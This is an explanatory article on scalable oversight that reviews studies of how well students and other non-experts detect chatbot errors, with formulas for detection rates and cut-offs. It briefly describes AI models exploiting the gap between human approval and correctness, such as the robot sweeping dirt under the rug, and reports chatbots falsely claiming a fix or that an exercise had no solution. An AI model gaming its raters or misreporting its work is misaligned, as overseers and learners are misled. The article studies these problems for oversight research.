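# Can non-experts oversee AI? Evidence from students who rely on chatbots

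## What is the problem of overseeing answers one cannot check, and why study students?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors on the task at hand. Many plans for controlling advanced AI need some solution to this problem because they rely on a person or a weaker AI model to decide whether the system's output is acceptable. People who learn from chatbots already face a small version of it.

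Suppose a beginner in statistics runs a test, gets a p-value of 0.03 and asks a chatbot what the number means. The chatbot replies that there is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis, the assumption of no real effect, is true. This is wrong because a p-value of 0.03 means that if there were no effect, data at least this extreme would turn up 3% of the time. It doesn't give the probability that the hypothesis is true. To spot the mistake, the beginner would need roughly the understanding they were asking for. The reply's tone doesn't help either. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* that most public chatbots sound confident and eloquent by default, even when the content is made up.

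This exchange is made up, but errors like it are common enough. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found errors in 167 of 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on statistics exams, about 7%. Thirty of those relied on the wrong scale for a variable in a regression, which a struggling student would be unlikely to notice. Learners do miss chatbot errors. In an experiment with planted errors, they had about a 15% chance of reporting one, according to the Stevens Institute's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025).

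### Training on approval

One beginner's verdict would matter little outside one homework set if nobody trained AI on verdicts of the same kind. Developers do, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices, so that it gives every answer a score r. The usual assumption is that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

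1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

so a bigger gap in score means a more predictable choice. Finally they train the chatbot to produce answers that score high.

That formula has no term for truth. The score tracks correctness if raters reliably prefer correct answers, but if they prefer a clear wrong answer to a clumsy right one, it tracks clarity, and training pushes the chatbot towards clear wrong answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) argues more generally that the reward model learns what people approve of, so a model trained on it can exploit any difference between what people approve of and what is good.

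The size of the gap depends on who is rating and what they are rating. Crowd workers do well at labelling simple images or sorting reviews into positive and negative, but according to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), they do badly at judging whether an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound or health advice is clinically appropriate. Replacing them with a language model doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since two models can agree with each other but disagree with a specialist.

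### Too little time, too little knowledge

Dario Amodei and colleagues described scalable oversight as a research problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), using an office-cleaning robot as their example. Ideally, the robot's training signal would be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. That takes too long to do for every training example, so developers rely on quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can do well on that signal by sweeping the mess under the rug. Among other remedies, they suggested combining a few careful evaluations with many quick ones and letting the system learn when the quick ones are reliable.

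The problem here is a shortage of time, since the user could tell a clean office from a dirty one if they had an afternoon to check. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe a harder situation, in which the system may outperform its supervisors on most of the skills relevant to the task. They want supervision, such as labels, reward signals or critiques, that keeps working after models reach roughly human-level performance. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) likewise concerns tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. The 2016 remedy requires at least occasional trustworthy evaluations, and a supervisor who lacks the necessary knowledge may not be able to produce even one, however much time they have.

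Cost is still a problem, though. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats human oversight as too expensive to apply to every action of a very powerful model. An increasingly popular solution is to give most of the checking to a cheaper AI model, which will typically be weaker than the system it oversees. The overseer who knows less than the system can therefore be a person or an AI model, and the evidence from students bears on human overseers.

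### What a machine can check

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The next day, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Hardly anyone is competent to referee even a handful of papers from a collection like this.

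Mathematicians can avoid this problem in a way that people in most subjects cannot, by writing a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formalising mathematics. Once a proof passes the check, a reader who cannot follow the argument can rely on it, and nobody needs a weaker judge to assess the proof.

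Somebody still has to confirm that the computer checked the right theorem. Xena gives the example of a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no positive whole-number solutions when n is 3 or more. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert sees this at once, but other cases take longer. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that come with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI never claimed that it did). Still, comparing two statements is usually a much smaller job than refereeing a proof.

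Medical advice, policy analysis and most research conclusions have no automatic checker like Lean. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates "crisp" tasks, where experts can verify success and reliably agree, from "fuzzy" ones, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. Fuzziness alone need not be a problem, since anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define one. The paper's concern is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted on little evidence that a medium called the luminiferous aether carried light waves, until later experiments and theory corrected them. An overseer who wrongly approves a powerful AI system may not get the same chance, because the harm can arrive before the correction. The competence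 of non-experts matters on tasks like these, where no machine can check the answer and approval is weak evidence that it is correct.

### Sandwiching, and why a classroom resembles it

If nobody can check a model's answers, nobody can tell how well its overseers are doing. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another group, the experts. The less capable group tries to get the model to perform reliably without any help or data from the experts, who judge the outcome only at the end.

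Cotra's main illustration was health advice. A large language model has been trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also on much debunked research and many uninformed social media posts. The question is whether people with no medical training can get only sound advice from it without consulting a doctor or a medical book. In Bowman and colleagues' full version of the design, the non-experts work until they are convinced they have succeeded, and then experts check the result. This tests whether the non-experts can tell when they have succeeded, which matters because no expert could check the work of a system that outperformed them all.

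Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified trial in which non-experts answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help, and an answer key stood in for the experts. The design depends on the participants lacking expertise, so the researchers excluded two of the ten from the results for beating the model's best score without its help.

A classroom has much the same parts. The learner cannot check the answer, or can do so only with effort, while the chatbot can often produce it. The teacher knows the answer and can score the learner's decision to accept or reject what the chatbot wrote. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) contrasts chatbots with teaching staff, who can review their own statements and ask a colleague. The researchers thought chatbot errors were especially hard to detect for learners who are already confused.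 An oversight experiment has to arrange for participants to lack knowledge, but students in a first statistics course already lack it, and a test at the start of the course can measure how much they know.

Whether the chatbot is the stronger party depends on the task. In a trial in UK classrooms, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), expert tutors checked 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, and flagged factual errors in five. A Gemini model that helped children with Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks, did far worse. Researchers coded 1,170 of its classroom turns for *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026). Of these, 555 involved a real mistake, and the model missed it in 371, which is two thirds of the turns with a mistake and 32% of all turns. A learner who misses the errors of such an unreliable chatbot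 has still failed as a judge, but the case only weakly resembles sandwiching because the chatbot did not have the right answer to give.

The classroom also covers only part of sandwiching. Cotra's non-experts can question the model at length, retrain it or build tools around it, while a student mostly reads an answer and either uses it or doesn't.

### Measuring a judge

The judge, here, is whoever decides whether an answer stands. Suppose that a learner reads 50 chatbot answers, of which 10 are wrong.

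| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of wrong answers that the judge marks as wrong | The learner marks 3 of the 10 wrong answers as wrong: 30% |
| False alarm rate | Share of right answers that the judge marks as wrong | The learner marks 4 of the 40 right answers as wrong: 10% |
| Calibration | How closely a person's confidence matches how often that person is right | The learner is 90% sure of ten verdicts and gets six right: overconfident by 30 points |
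| Overreliance | Accepting an AI answer that is wrong | The learner copies the false account of the p-value into an essay |
| Deference | Accepting the AI's answer without checking it | The learner hands in the chatbot's answer unchecked, and it happens to be right |

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate beside it. A learner who rejects everything detects 100% of errors and is useless as a judge. If the two rates are equal, the learner accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and acceptance carries no information about correctness. The learner in the table does a little better than that. They accept 43 answers, 7 of them wrong, so their checking has brought the share of wrong answers down from 20% to about 16%. In general, if a share w of the answers is wrong, d is the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then the share of wrong answers among those the judge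 accepts is

w(1 − d) / [w(1 − d) + (1 − w)(1 − f)].

Overreliance and deference are easy to confuse, but a student can work through an answer carefully and still accept a mistake, which is overreliance without deference. Deference can be sensible when errors are rare. If a tutor makes five errors in 3,617 messages, a learner with a false alarm rate of 5% would query about 180 correct messages to catch at most five wrong ones. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a case where deference is less sensible. A chatbot repeatedly failed to fix faulty code, then told the student that the code had no fault and that the exercise therefore had no solution.

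Bowman and colleagues measured calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence, finding the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps. For example, if answers given with 42% confidence are right 39% of the time, the gap is 3 percentage points. Calibration matters for oversight because a judge who can tell when they don't know enough to decide a case can pass it to someone else.

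### From students to overseers

The studies of students were designed to investigate learning. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, the source of the 15% figure, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) examined how factual errors affect learners with different backgrounds. They measured learning outcomes and self-efficacy (belief in one's own ability) as well as error detection. Applying such results to people who oversee AI is an inference, and it could overestimate or underestimate how well those people detect errors.

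Students may be worse at judging AI answers than real overseers would be. They mainly want to understand the material or finish the exercise, and looking for faults is secondary even when researchers pay them for it. An overseer would have training, instructions and perhaps help from methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers.

But students' task is easier in some respects. The material is elementary and the right answer is in the textbook, whereas an overseer of a system at the edge of human knowledge has no textbook. Students also meet mistakes that are accidental or that a researcher planted, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that a model trained on a judge's approval will tend to make the mistakes that judge is least likely to catch.

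The student data alone cannot show which of these effects is larger. Experiments that recruit non-experts to judge AI answers provide a useful comparison. If those judges miss errors about as often as students do on comparable material, lack of knowledge is the more likely cause, and the student figures carry over reasonably well. If they do much better, the figures probably reflect how students work more than what non-experts can notice.

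## How often do learners notice that a chatbot is wrong?

Estimates of the share of chatbot errors that learners notice range from about 15% to 92%. Both figures come from experiments in which the researchers knew which answers were wrong, but the learners had different tasks. Some were trying to learn statistics and could choose to report mistakes, while others had to judge whether each solution was right. Two more experiments give no comparable rate but help explain the gap. In one, school pupils rated vague answers almost as highly as good ones. In the other, learners got better at mathematics with feedback that was always wrong.

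### Errors planted in a statistics lesson

The 15% figure comes from Li and colleagues, who built a chatbot for introductory statistics and put it in a learning environment like those of online course platforms. The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and used the chatbot as they saw fit. On each topic, the chatbot made a factual error that the researchers had written in advance.

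Each chatbot reply had a button for reporting problems. The researchers told participants to use it for any issue they noticed and offered a small bonus to encourage reports. Participants could also look things up in an online textbook or with a search engine. Even so, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens. Their accuracy on the practice problems was 25 to 30%, compared with 60 to 66% for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

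Practice scores fell by half or more when the chatbot made mistakes, so it is unlikely that most learners saw the mistake, ignored it and just didn't report it. Even if everyone the chatbot misled got every problem wrong, at most about half of the learners can have done as well as the error-free group. Some of the others may have spotted the error but been unable to work out the right answer. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but such differences seem unlikely to account for a gap of 30 points or more.

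So the button probably didn't record every error that learners noticed, but many learners did believe the chatbot. Some of them looked up a reply only if it clashed with what they already thought, which is a poor way for a beginner to decide what to check.

### Verdicts on four physics solutions

The 92% comes from a much smaller study, *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026), which used errors that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made on its own rather than planted ones. The researchers gave the model questions from two standard multiple-choice tests of basic physics concepts, showing it each question 100 times as a screenshot. It was right in 76% of attempts on 20 mechanics questions and 57% on 26 questions about electricity and magnetism. On some questions, it chose the same wrong option nearly every time.

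Deutsch and Oca showed 38 engineering students at a single university one stable failure and one correct solution from each subject. The students had all taken, or were taking, a course in at least one of the two subjects. They saw each question with the option GPT-5.1 had chosen and a brief rationale, and judged whether the solution was correct. Deutsch and Oca told them not to use AI.

| Question | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who rejected it |
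|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 36 of 38 |
| Mechanics 2 | Right | 4 of 38 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 34 of 38 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Right | 12 of 38 |

The students therefore rejected 70 of 76 wrong solutions, a detection rate of 92.1%, and 16 of 76 right ones, a false alarm rate of 21.1%. (One sentence in the paper describes them as worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, but the counts show the opposite.)

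Students who used AI more often tended to give fewer correct verdicts (rank correlation −0.364). The correlation covers all four verdicts, including those on correct solutions, so it doesn't show that heavy users missed more errors. The average student got 3.4 of the 4 verdicts right, which means the result rests on differences of only one or two verdicts among 38 people. The correlation also doesn't show whether using AI dulls judgement or weaker students use AI more.

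### Separating ability from suspicion

A detection rate depends both on how well a judge can tell wrong answers from right ones and on how ready they are to call an answer wrong. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every answer arouses some degree of suspicion in the judge. Wrong answers arouse more on average, but some arouse less than some right answers do. The theory models suspicion as two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. The judge rejects any answer that arouses more suspicion than their cut-off.

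The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the judge's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate).

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A judge who can't tell right answers from wrong ones has a d′ of 0. The position of the cut-off is

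c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)].

If c is 0, the cut-off lies halfway between the two centres. A negative c means the judge leans towards rejecting answers, and a positive c means they lean towards accepting them.

For the engineering students, z(0.921) is 1.41 and z(0.211) is −0.80, which gives a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of about −0.3. They could tell right solutions from wrong ones quite well, but they leaned towards rejecting solutions. A judge with the same sensitivity and no bias either way would be right about 87% of the time on an even mix of right and wrong solutions.

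The d′ of 2.2 rests on only four solutions, so it can't be taken as a general figure for engineering students. d′ is about 2.9 for the two mechanics solutions and about 1.7 for the two electricity solutions. Much of that difference comes from the 12 students who rejected one correct electricity solution, and a different question might have given a different number.

The 15% from the statistics lesson isn't enough to calculate d′, because the formula also needs a false alarm rate and Stevens gives only the share of errors that learners reported. The result depends heavily on that missing rate. If the learners flagged 1% of the chatbot's correct replies, their d′ was about 1.3, which would mean they were fairly good at telling wrong replies from correct ones but reluctant to report errors. If they flagged 5%, it was about 0.6. If they flagged 15%, it was zero, and their reports carried no information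 about which replies were wrong. To match the engineering students, they would have had to flag fewer than one correct reply in a thousand.

### Vague answers and useless verdicts

Students who are asked to judge every answer may still judge badly. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) gave 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 six science problems each and let them question ChatGPT 3.5 freely. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, either specific or vague. The pupils had to rate every reply on a three-point scale. The researchers separately coded each reply as high-level if it explained a mechanism or helped with the problem, or low-level if it was vague, general or circular.

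Pupils gave one of the top two ratings to 71.4% of the low-level replies and 75.9% of the high-level ones. Their ability to tell the two apart, measured by d′, averaged 0.07, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Only 16 of the 63 pupils agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time.

This result is bleak, but it shouldn't be read as "pupils accept 71% of errors". The low-level replies were unhelpful but not necessarily false. Also, the middle rating described a reply as general or incomplete and not fully helpful, which is roughly what the researchers meant by low-level. A pupil who gave a vague reply that rating had arguably judged it correctly, yet the analysis counted them as having accepted it. If many pupils gave vague replies the middle rating and good ones the top rating, merging the two ratings would have hidden some of their ability to tell the replies apart.

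A later study suggests that pupils aren't always this indiscriminate. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 the same kind of problems to solve with a chatbot, mostly the newer GPT-4o mini, and asked them whether its replies were correct. Pupils' judgements varied with how well specified the prompt was, and more so among those who had attended a workshop on how chatbots fail. They still scored only 10 to 11 out of 20 on their final answers, even with a chatbot available.

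### Learning from feedback that is always wrong

*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether wrong feedback hurts learning, as one would expect if learners often believe false statements. In this preregistered randomised experiment, 252 learners worked on twelve mathematics problems. One group received accurate feedback written by a language model, a second received feedback that contained the model's errors on half of the problems, a third received feedback with errors on every problem, and a fourth received no feedback. The researchers measured learning by asking the same questions before and after each lesson.

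Learners who received only wrong feedback improved significantly, and by more than those who received no feedback. So did learners who received only correct feedback. The all-wrong group also spent more time on the task and reported more confusion than the no-feedback group. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. Learners' ratings support this explanation, since they rated the feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained.

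That explanation is plausible, but the errors may also have been less damaging than they sound, because an explanation can get the final answer wrong and still set the problem up correctly. In an experiment by Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, people who saw explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers learned less than people who saw correct explanations, but more than people who saw only the correct answer. So a learner might gain from bad feedback without noticing what is wrong with it. An accuracy rating doesn't show which errors the learner caught, so it can't settle the question either.

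The group whose feedback was wrong half the time is especially relevant to oversight, because most real chatbots are also right some of the time. This group showed no significant gain. Perhaps learners soon stop trusting feedback that is always wrong, but have to judge each piece of feedback when some of it is right. One group's lack of a significant gain is weak evidence for this explanation.

These findings don't contradict the harm seen in the statistics lesson, because faulty help can be better than no help and still much worse than correct help. Steinbach and colleagues compared wrong feedback with no feedback, whereas Li and colleagues compared a faulty chatbot with a sound one.

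### What the learners had to do

| Experiment | Learners | Source of the errors | Learners' task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 177 learners of statistics | Researchers planted them | Learn, and report any problem noticed | About 15% of errors reported; false alarm rate not given |
| Deutsch and Oca | 38 engineering students | GPT-5.1's own mistakes | Accept or reject each of four solutions | 92.1% detection, 21.1% false alarms |
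| Steinbach and colleagues | 252 learners of mathematics | A language model's mistakes, in proportions the researchers set | Solve problems with the feedback | No detection rate; lower accuracy ratings when errors were more common |
| Abdelghani and colleagues | 63 school pupils | Vague replies from ChatGPT 3.5 | Rate how useful each reply was | 71.4% of poor and 75.9% of good replies accepted |

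The experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly how much each difference contributes. The most obvious difference is whether learners had to reach a verdict. The engineering students had to say yes or no to a solution before they could move on. In the statistics lesson, the instructions and the bonus encouraged learners to report errors, but learners did not have to judge whether each reply was true.

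Knowing that chatbots make mistakes is not enough to make people check their answers. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, studied 19 high-school students on a summer course about AI. Before the lesson on false outputs, all of them said they understood well that language models can produce inaccurate information. But the precautions they took when searching for facts and sources didn't match this understanding.

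At the other extreme, a teacher can make finding the error the whole assignment. *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas, 2026) reports a trial of this with 220 students in an algorithms course. On each of six homework assignments, some students solved a hard problem while others had ChatGPT attempt it and then explained what was wrong with its solution. The groups swapped roles halfway through the semester. Students got higher homework marks when they evaluated ChatGPT's solutions, but exam results did not differ.

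The instructors had picked problems on which ChatGPT consistently gave incomplete or incorrect solutions. A student who assumed there was a flaw would therefore almost always have been right, whereas a real overseer has to decide whether there is a flaw at all. The marks also came from two different kinds of exercise. For both reasons, they are weak evidence that criticising an answer is easier than producing one, which would be good news for oversight if true.

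A forced verdict is the closer comparison for training on human feedback, because raters must choose between the answers in front of them. The 15% therefore probably understates how attentive raters are, but 92% isn't necessarily the right number either. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts to verify an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and they disagreed with only 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct ratings. Their d′ was about 1.1, half that of the engineering students, and they leaned towards accepting the ratings.

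This may be partly because teaching quality is harder to judge than the answer to a multiple-choice physics question. The experts caught larger errors more often: 29% of ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four.

### Short answers and long conversations

The engineering students had about the easiest format for judging a solution. They could work out the right option themselves and compare it with the letter GPT-5.1 had chosen. If the two differed, they could reject the solution without finding the faulty step in the rationale. They had also taken, or were taking, relevant coursework, which makes this independent check possible.

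Chatbots rarely give learners a single short answer to check. A false statement may appear in the middle of a long reply that is otherwise correct, and the learner may build on it for several turns before noticing anything odd. In a follow-up experiment, Li and colleagues found that errors of logic were easier to detect when the chatbot was less wordy. Programming students get evidence of a mistake from outside the conversation when their code won't run, but they may not be able to use it. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* describes a student who couldn't understand an error message while the chatbot claimed to have fixed the error.

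The detection rate for errors in programming answers seems to be well below the physics result and far above the statistics one. Deutsch and Oca cite work by Kabir and colleagues (2024) on ChatGPT's answers to questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Participants missed errors in nearly 40% of cases, which implies a detection rate of a little over 60%.

Errors can also be as small as one digit. In the UK classroom trial of LearnLM, one of the five flawed drafts had the tutor ask a pupil, "So you're saying the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2?" The human supervisor changed the 2 to a 3. A pupil who was unsure about common factors could easily have missed the error.

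### How common the errors are

Half of the solutions in the physics survey were wrong. The chatbots that students use are often much more accurate, and when they are, it is reasonable to be less suspicious of their answers.

In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, 7% of GPT-4's feedback was wrong, even though it had the instructors' correct solutions. If the engineering students caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates when judging that feedback, about three quarters of the feedback they rejected would be correct. Most people would rightly respond by becoming less suspicious.

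Signal detection theory gives the cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes overall, if a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad. When a share w of the answers is wrong, it is

c = ln[(1 − w) / w] / d′.

When half the answers are wrong, the best cut-off for a judge with a d′ of 2.2 is 0, and the judge detects 87% of errors. When 7% are wrong, the best cut-off rises to about 1.2 and the same judge detects 48%. At LearnLM's much lower error rate, the judge would detect about 3%. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is the same in all three cases. Detection falls because the judge stops acting on weak suspicions, which are nearly always false when errors are rare.

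Real learners don't calculate cut-offs, and nobody has shown that the people in the statistics lesson were responding to how rare errors were. Their practice scores suggest that many never suspected an error. Still, the calculation shows why a detection rate from a test with many errors can't be assumed to hold for a system that is nearly always right. It also shows that an overseer told to "minimise mistakes" would use too high a cut-off if one missed error could be catastrophic. The cut-off should then be much lower than this formula puts it, and the overseer would have to accept many false alarms.

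### Noticing without reporting

Experimenters see only what learners press, tick or write down, and people often notice a problem without acting on it. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of computer science students who worked with a tutor they believed to be human or AI, participants who noticed a mistake usually explained it away or played it down. One student's AI tutor accepted an incorrect description of which kind of item some code removed from a list. The student realised this only on seeing the model answers, and then called the mistake "expected", because AI doesn't remember much. Students reacted similarly to mistakes by tutors they thought were human, so politeness towards a machine does not fully explain their reactions.

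The French pupils similarly used a suggested prompt about three quarters of the time after judging it to be poor. Only 14 of the 63 asked ChatGPT any follow-up questions across all six problems, for a total of 22. In Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils who had attended the workshop were not significantly better than the others at telling good prompts from poor ones, but they were much more likely to follow up on a poor reply. After accepting a vague prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for pupils without the workshop.

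Experts in the *EduPanel* study had the same habit. They gave clearly lower agreement scores to planted errors than to correct ratings, so they had noticed that something was wrong. But when they could revise their own ratings after seeing the AI's, they did so almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). An oversight scheme that recorded only the final ratings would have missed most of what the experts had noticed.

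The problem is worse for figures from ordinary classroom use, where nobody knows how many errors the chatbot made. Students quoted in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) mostly describe invented citations and made-up facts. The researchers suspect that students report these errors because they are easy to check rather than because they are the most common, since anyone can look up whether a reference exists. *WIP* (2025), a work-in-progress paper on an AI tutor for circuit analysis, reports that one of 66 student responses mentioned errors in the feedback. Another student complained that the tutor had marked an answer wrong even though it matched the tutor's own solution, but the researchers filed that response under "Other".

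## What difference does knowing the subject make?

The engineering students who rejected 92% of wrong physics solutions had some training in the subject, and someone who knows a subject can check an answer in ways a beginner can't. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it catches every case but flags 5% of healthy people. A chatbot says that someone who tests positive has a 95% chance of having it.

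A person who knows some probability can solve the problem themselves. Among 1,000 people, one is ill and about 50 healthy people test positive, so someone who tests positive has a 1 in 51 chance of being ill, or about 2%. They can also check the chatbot's reasoning and find the mistake, which is that it leaves out how rare the disease is. Or they can see that the chatbot's answer is implausible without calculating the right one, because about 5% of people test positive but only 0.1% are ill, so most people who test positive must be healthy.

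A beginner can judge the answer only by what they already believe, or by its style and how confident it sounds. Existing beliefs make matters worse here, because it is natural to guess that a test with a 5% error rate is right 95% of the time. Style and confidence are also poor guides.

Specialists do check in the ways described above. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), researchers watched experts assess an AI system that answers questions about scholarly papers. The experts compared its answers with the papers themselves and asked questions to test particular abilities. One expert caught an error in which the system treated two mutually exclusive states as compatible.

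*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on a tournament in which 23 experienced trivia players, in small teams, answered hard questions with two AI teammates. For each question, a team gave its own answer, saw the AIs' answers and then settled on a final one, and the researchers recorded what it based that decision on. Teams were right 92.4% of the time when they relied on their own knowledge and 52.3% of the time when they went by the AIs' stated confidence. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of knowledge, since teams presumably relied on it for questions they knew something about. Teams also went by stated confidence in only about 2% of decisions.

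Even these players often did not know the answer, and only 42.8% of their own first answers were right. When they did not know, they tended to pick AI explanations that contained quotations or familiar wording, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right.

Surface cues may also become less useful as AI improves. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), language models checked one another's work. One model rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong mathematics solutions but only 17% of a stronger model's. The stronger models made fewer obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves. People who rely on the same cues would probably also miss more of a stronger model's errors.

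### Doubting a correct solution

People who don't know a subject can also doubt answers that are right. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, Suárez and González (2026) worked with 20 trainee physics teachers. The students first listed the criteria they would use to judge whether a classmate's solution was valid. They then spent about 75 minutes in small groups on an integral calculus problem about the electric field near a charged rod. Finally, each student asked ChatGPT or Gemini to solve the problem, then read the solution once and gave a first judgement.

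All 20 AI solutions were correct and stayed within what the course expected of students. Nobody accepted one at first reading.

| Student's own attempt | Accepted | Leaned towards accepting, but wanted to check something | Did not accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem at least in part (8) | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Reached no consistent result (12) | 0 | 10 | 2 |

The two groups reached similar verdicts for different reasons. Students who had solved the problem at least in part checked the signs, the units, the logic of the procedure and whether it matched the question. This didn't always help. One of them would not accept the AI's solution because it used a vector approach that the class hadn't used. The other 12 had trouble following the mathematics. One wrote that, without understanding the integration steps, "I cannot accept the solution as valid".

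That is an honest answer, and much better than pretending to follow. It would also be unfair to count these responses as false alarms, because not accepting a solution didn't mean judging it wrong. But a student who doubts a correct solution because its integrals are hard would presumably doubt a wrong one with equally hard integrals just as much, so their doubt doesn't help anyone tell the two apart. Lack of expertise can therefore lead to unfounded doubt as well as unfounded trust.

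The students were probably more cautious than usual, because they had just written down criteria and struggled with a hard problem. Since no solution was wrong, the study can't show whether the eight stronger students would have caught an error.

In *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them*, Borse, Bralin and colleagues (2026) showed 24 lab groups from an introductory physics course a solution that did have a flaw. OpenAI's o4-mini had to plot the height of a small sphere as it rolled down the inside of a spinning bowl. The model skipped the numerical integration that the plot required and gave only a rough qualitative answer.

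Fifteen of the groups had prepared by solving a simpler problem about a rolling sphere. Many of them accepted the AI's solution because it looked polished and organised. Several others were sceptical, but often because of their misconceptions about physics. If the researchers had only counted rejections, the sceptical groups would have looked like good judges, but they might have rejected a correct solution for the same reasons.

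The other nine groups had prepared by criticising an AI solution to the simpler problem, guided by 15 questions. They raised the same objections as experts more often, including the missing integration. So a group that can solve a related problem may still need practice at criticising solutions. This evidence is only suggestive, because whole lab sections received the same preparation and the researchers report patterns rather than counts.

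### Taking the task apart or handing it over

Real work with AI often involves much more than reading one solution. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The task came from a data-science hiring process, and participants had 30 minutes to complete it.

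The task's data didn't record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to construct a stand-in. Without guidance, the agent built the stand-in from the same variables it then used for prediction. For example, it might label anyone who works long hours and attends few meetings as "likely to leave", then train a model on hours and meetings. That model would be very accurate because it recovers the definition, but it would have learned nothing about who leaves. In the researchers' tests, such models typically scored 90% or more.

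Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on how they rated their own data-science experience. Experts more often explored the data, split the task into parts and questioned the agent's choices. Novices more often pasted in the instructions, delegated the work and gave the result a quick look. The novices' notebooks were about 15 percentage points more complete, but experts averaged 51% on questions about what they had built, compared with 22% for novices.

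Expertise didn't reliably protect people from the circular reasoning, though. It appeared in 11 of the 15 notebooks with a working model. Four of the six experts who had built a model made the mistake, as did seven of the nine novices, and none of them noticed. The only two people who noticed or deliberately avoided the problem were data scientists. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding, including one who had handed the whole task to a set of AI subagents and ran out of time before reviewing what they produced.

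The novices' ways of making up for not knowing the subject didn't work well. Two asked the AI to check its own work, and neither found the flaw. Another kept reading while admitting, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". In a separate exercise without AI, more than half of the participants caught most of the errors visible in the text of an analysis, but almost nobody caught errors that required comparing a claim with its evidence. For example, nobody objected to an explanation of what a negative correlation would mean, even though the actual correlation was −0.005, which is practically zero.

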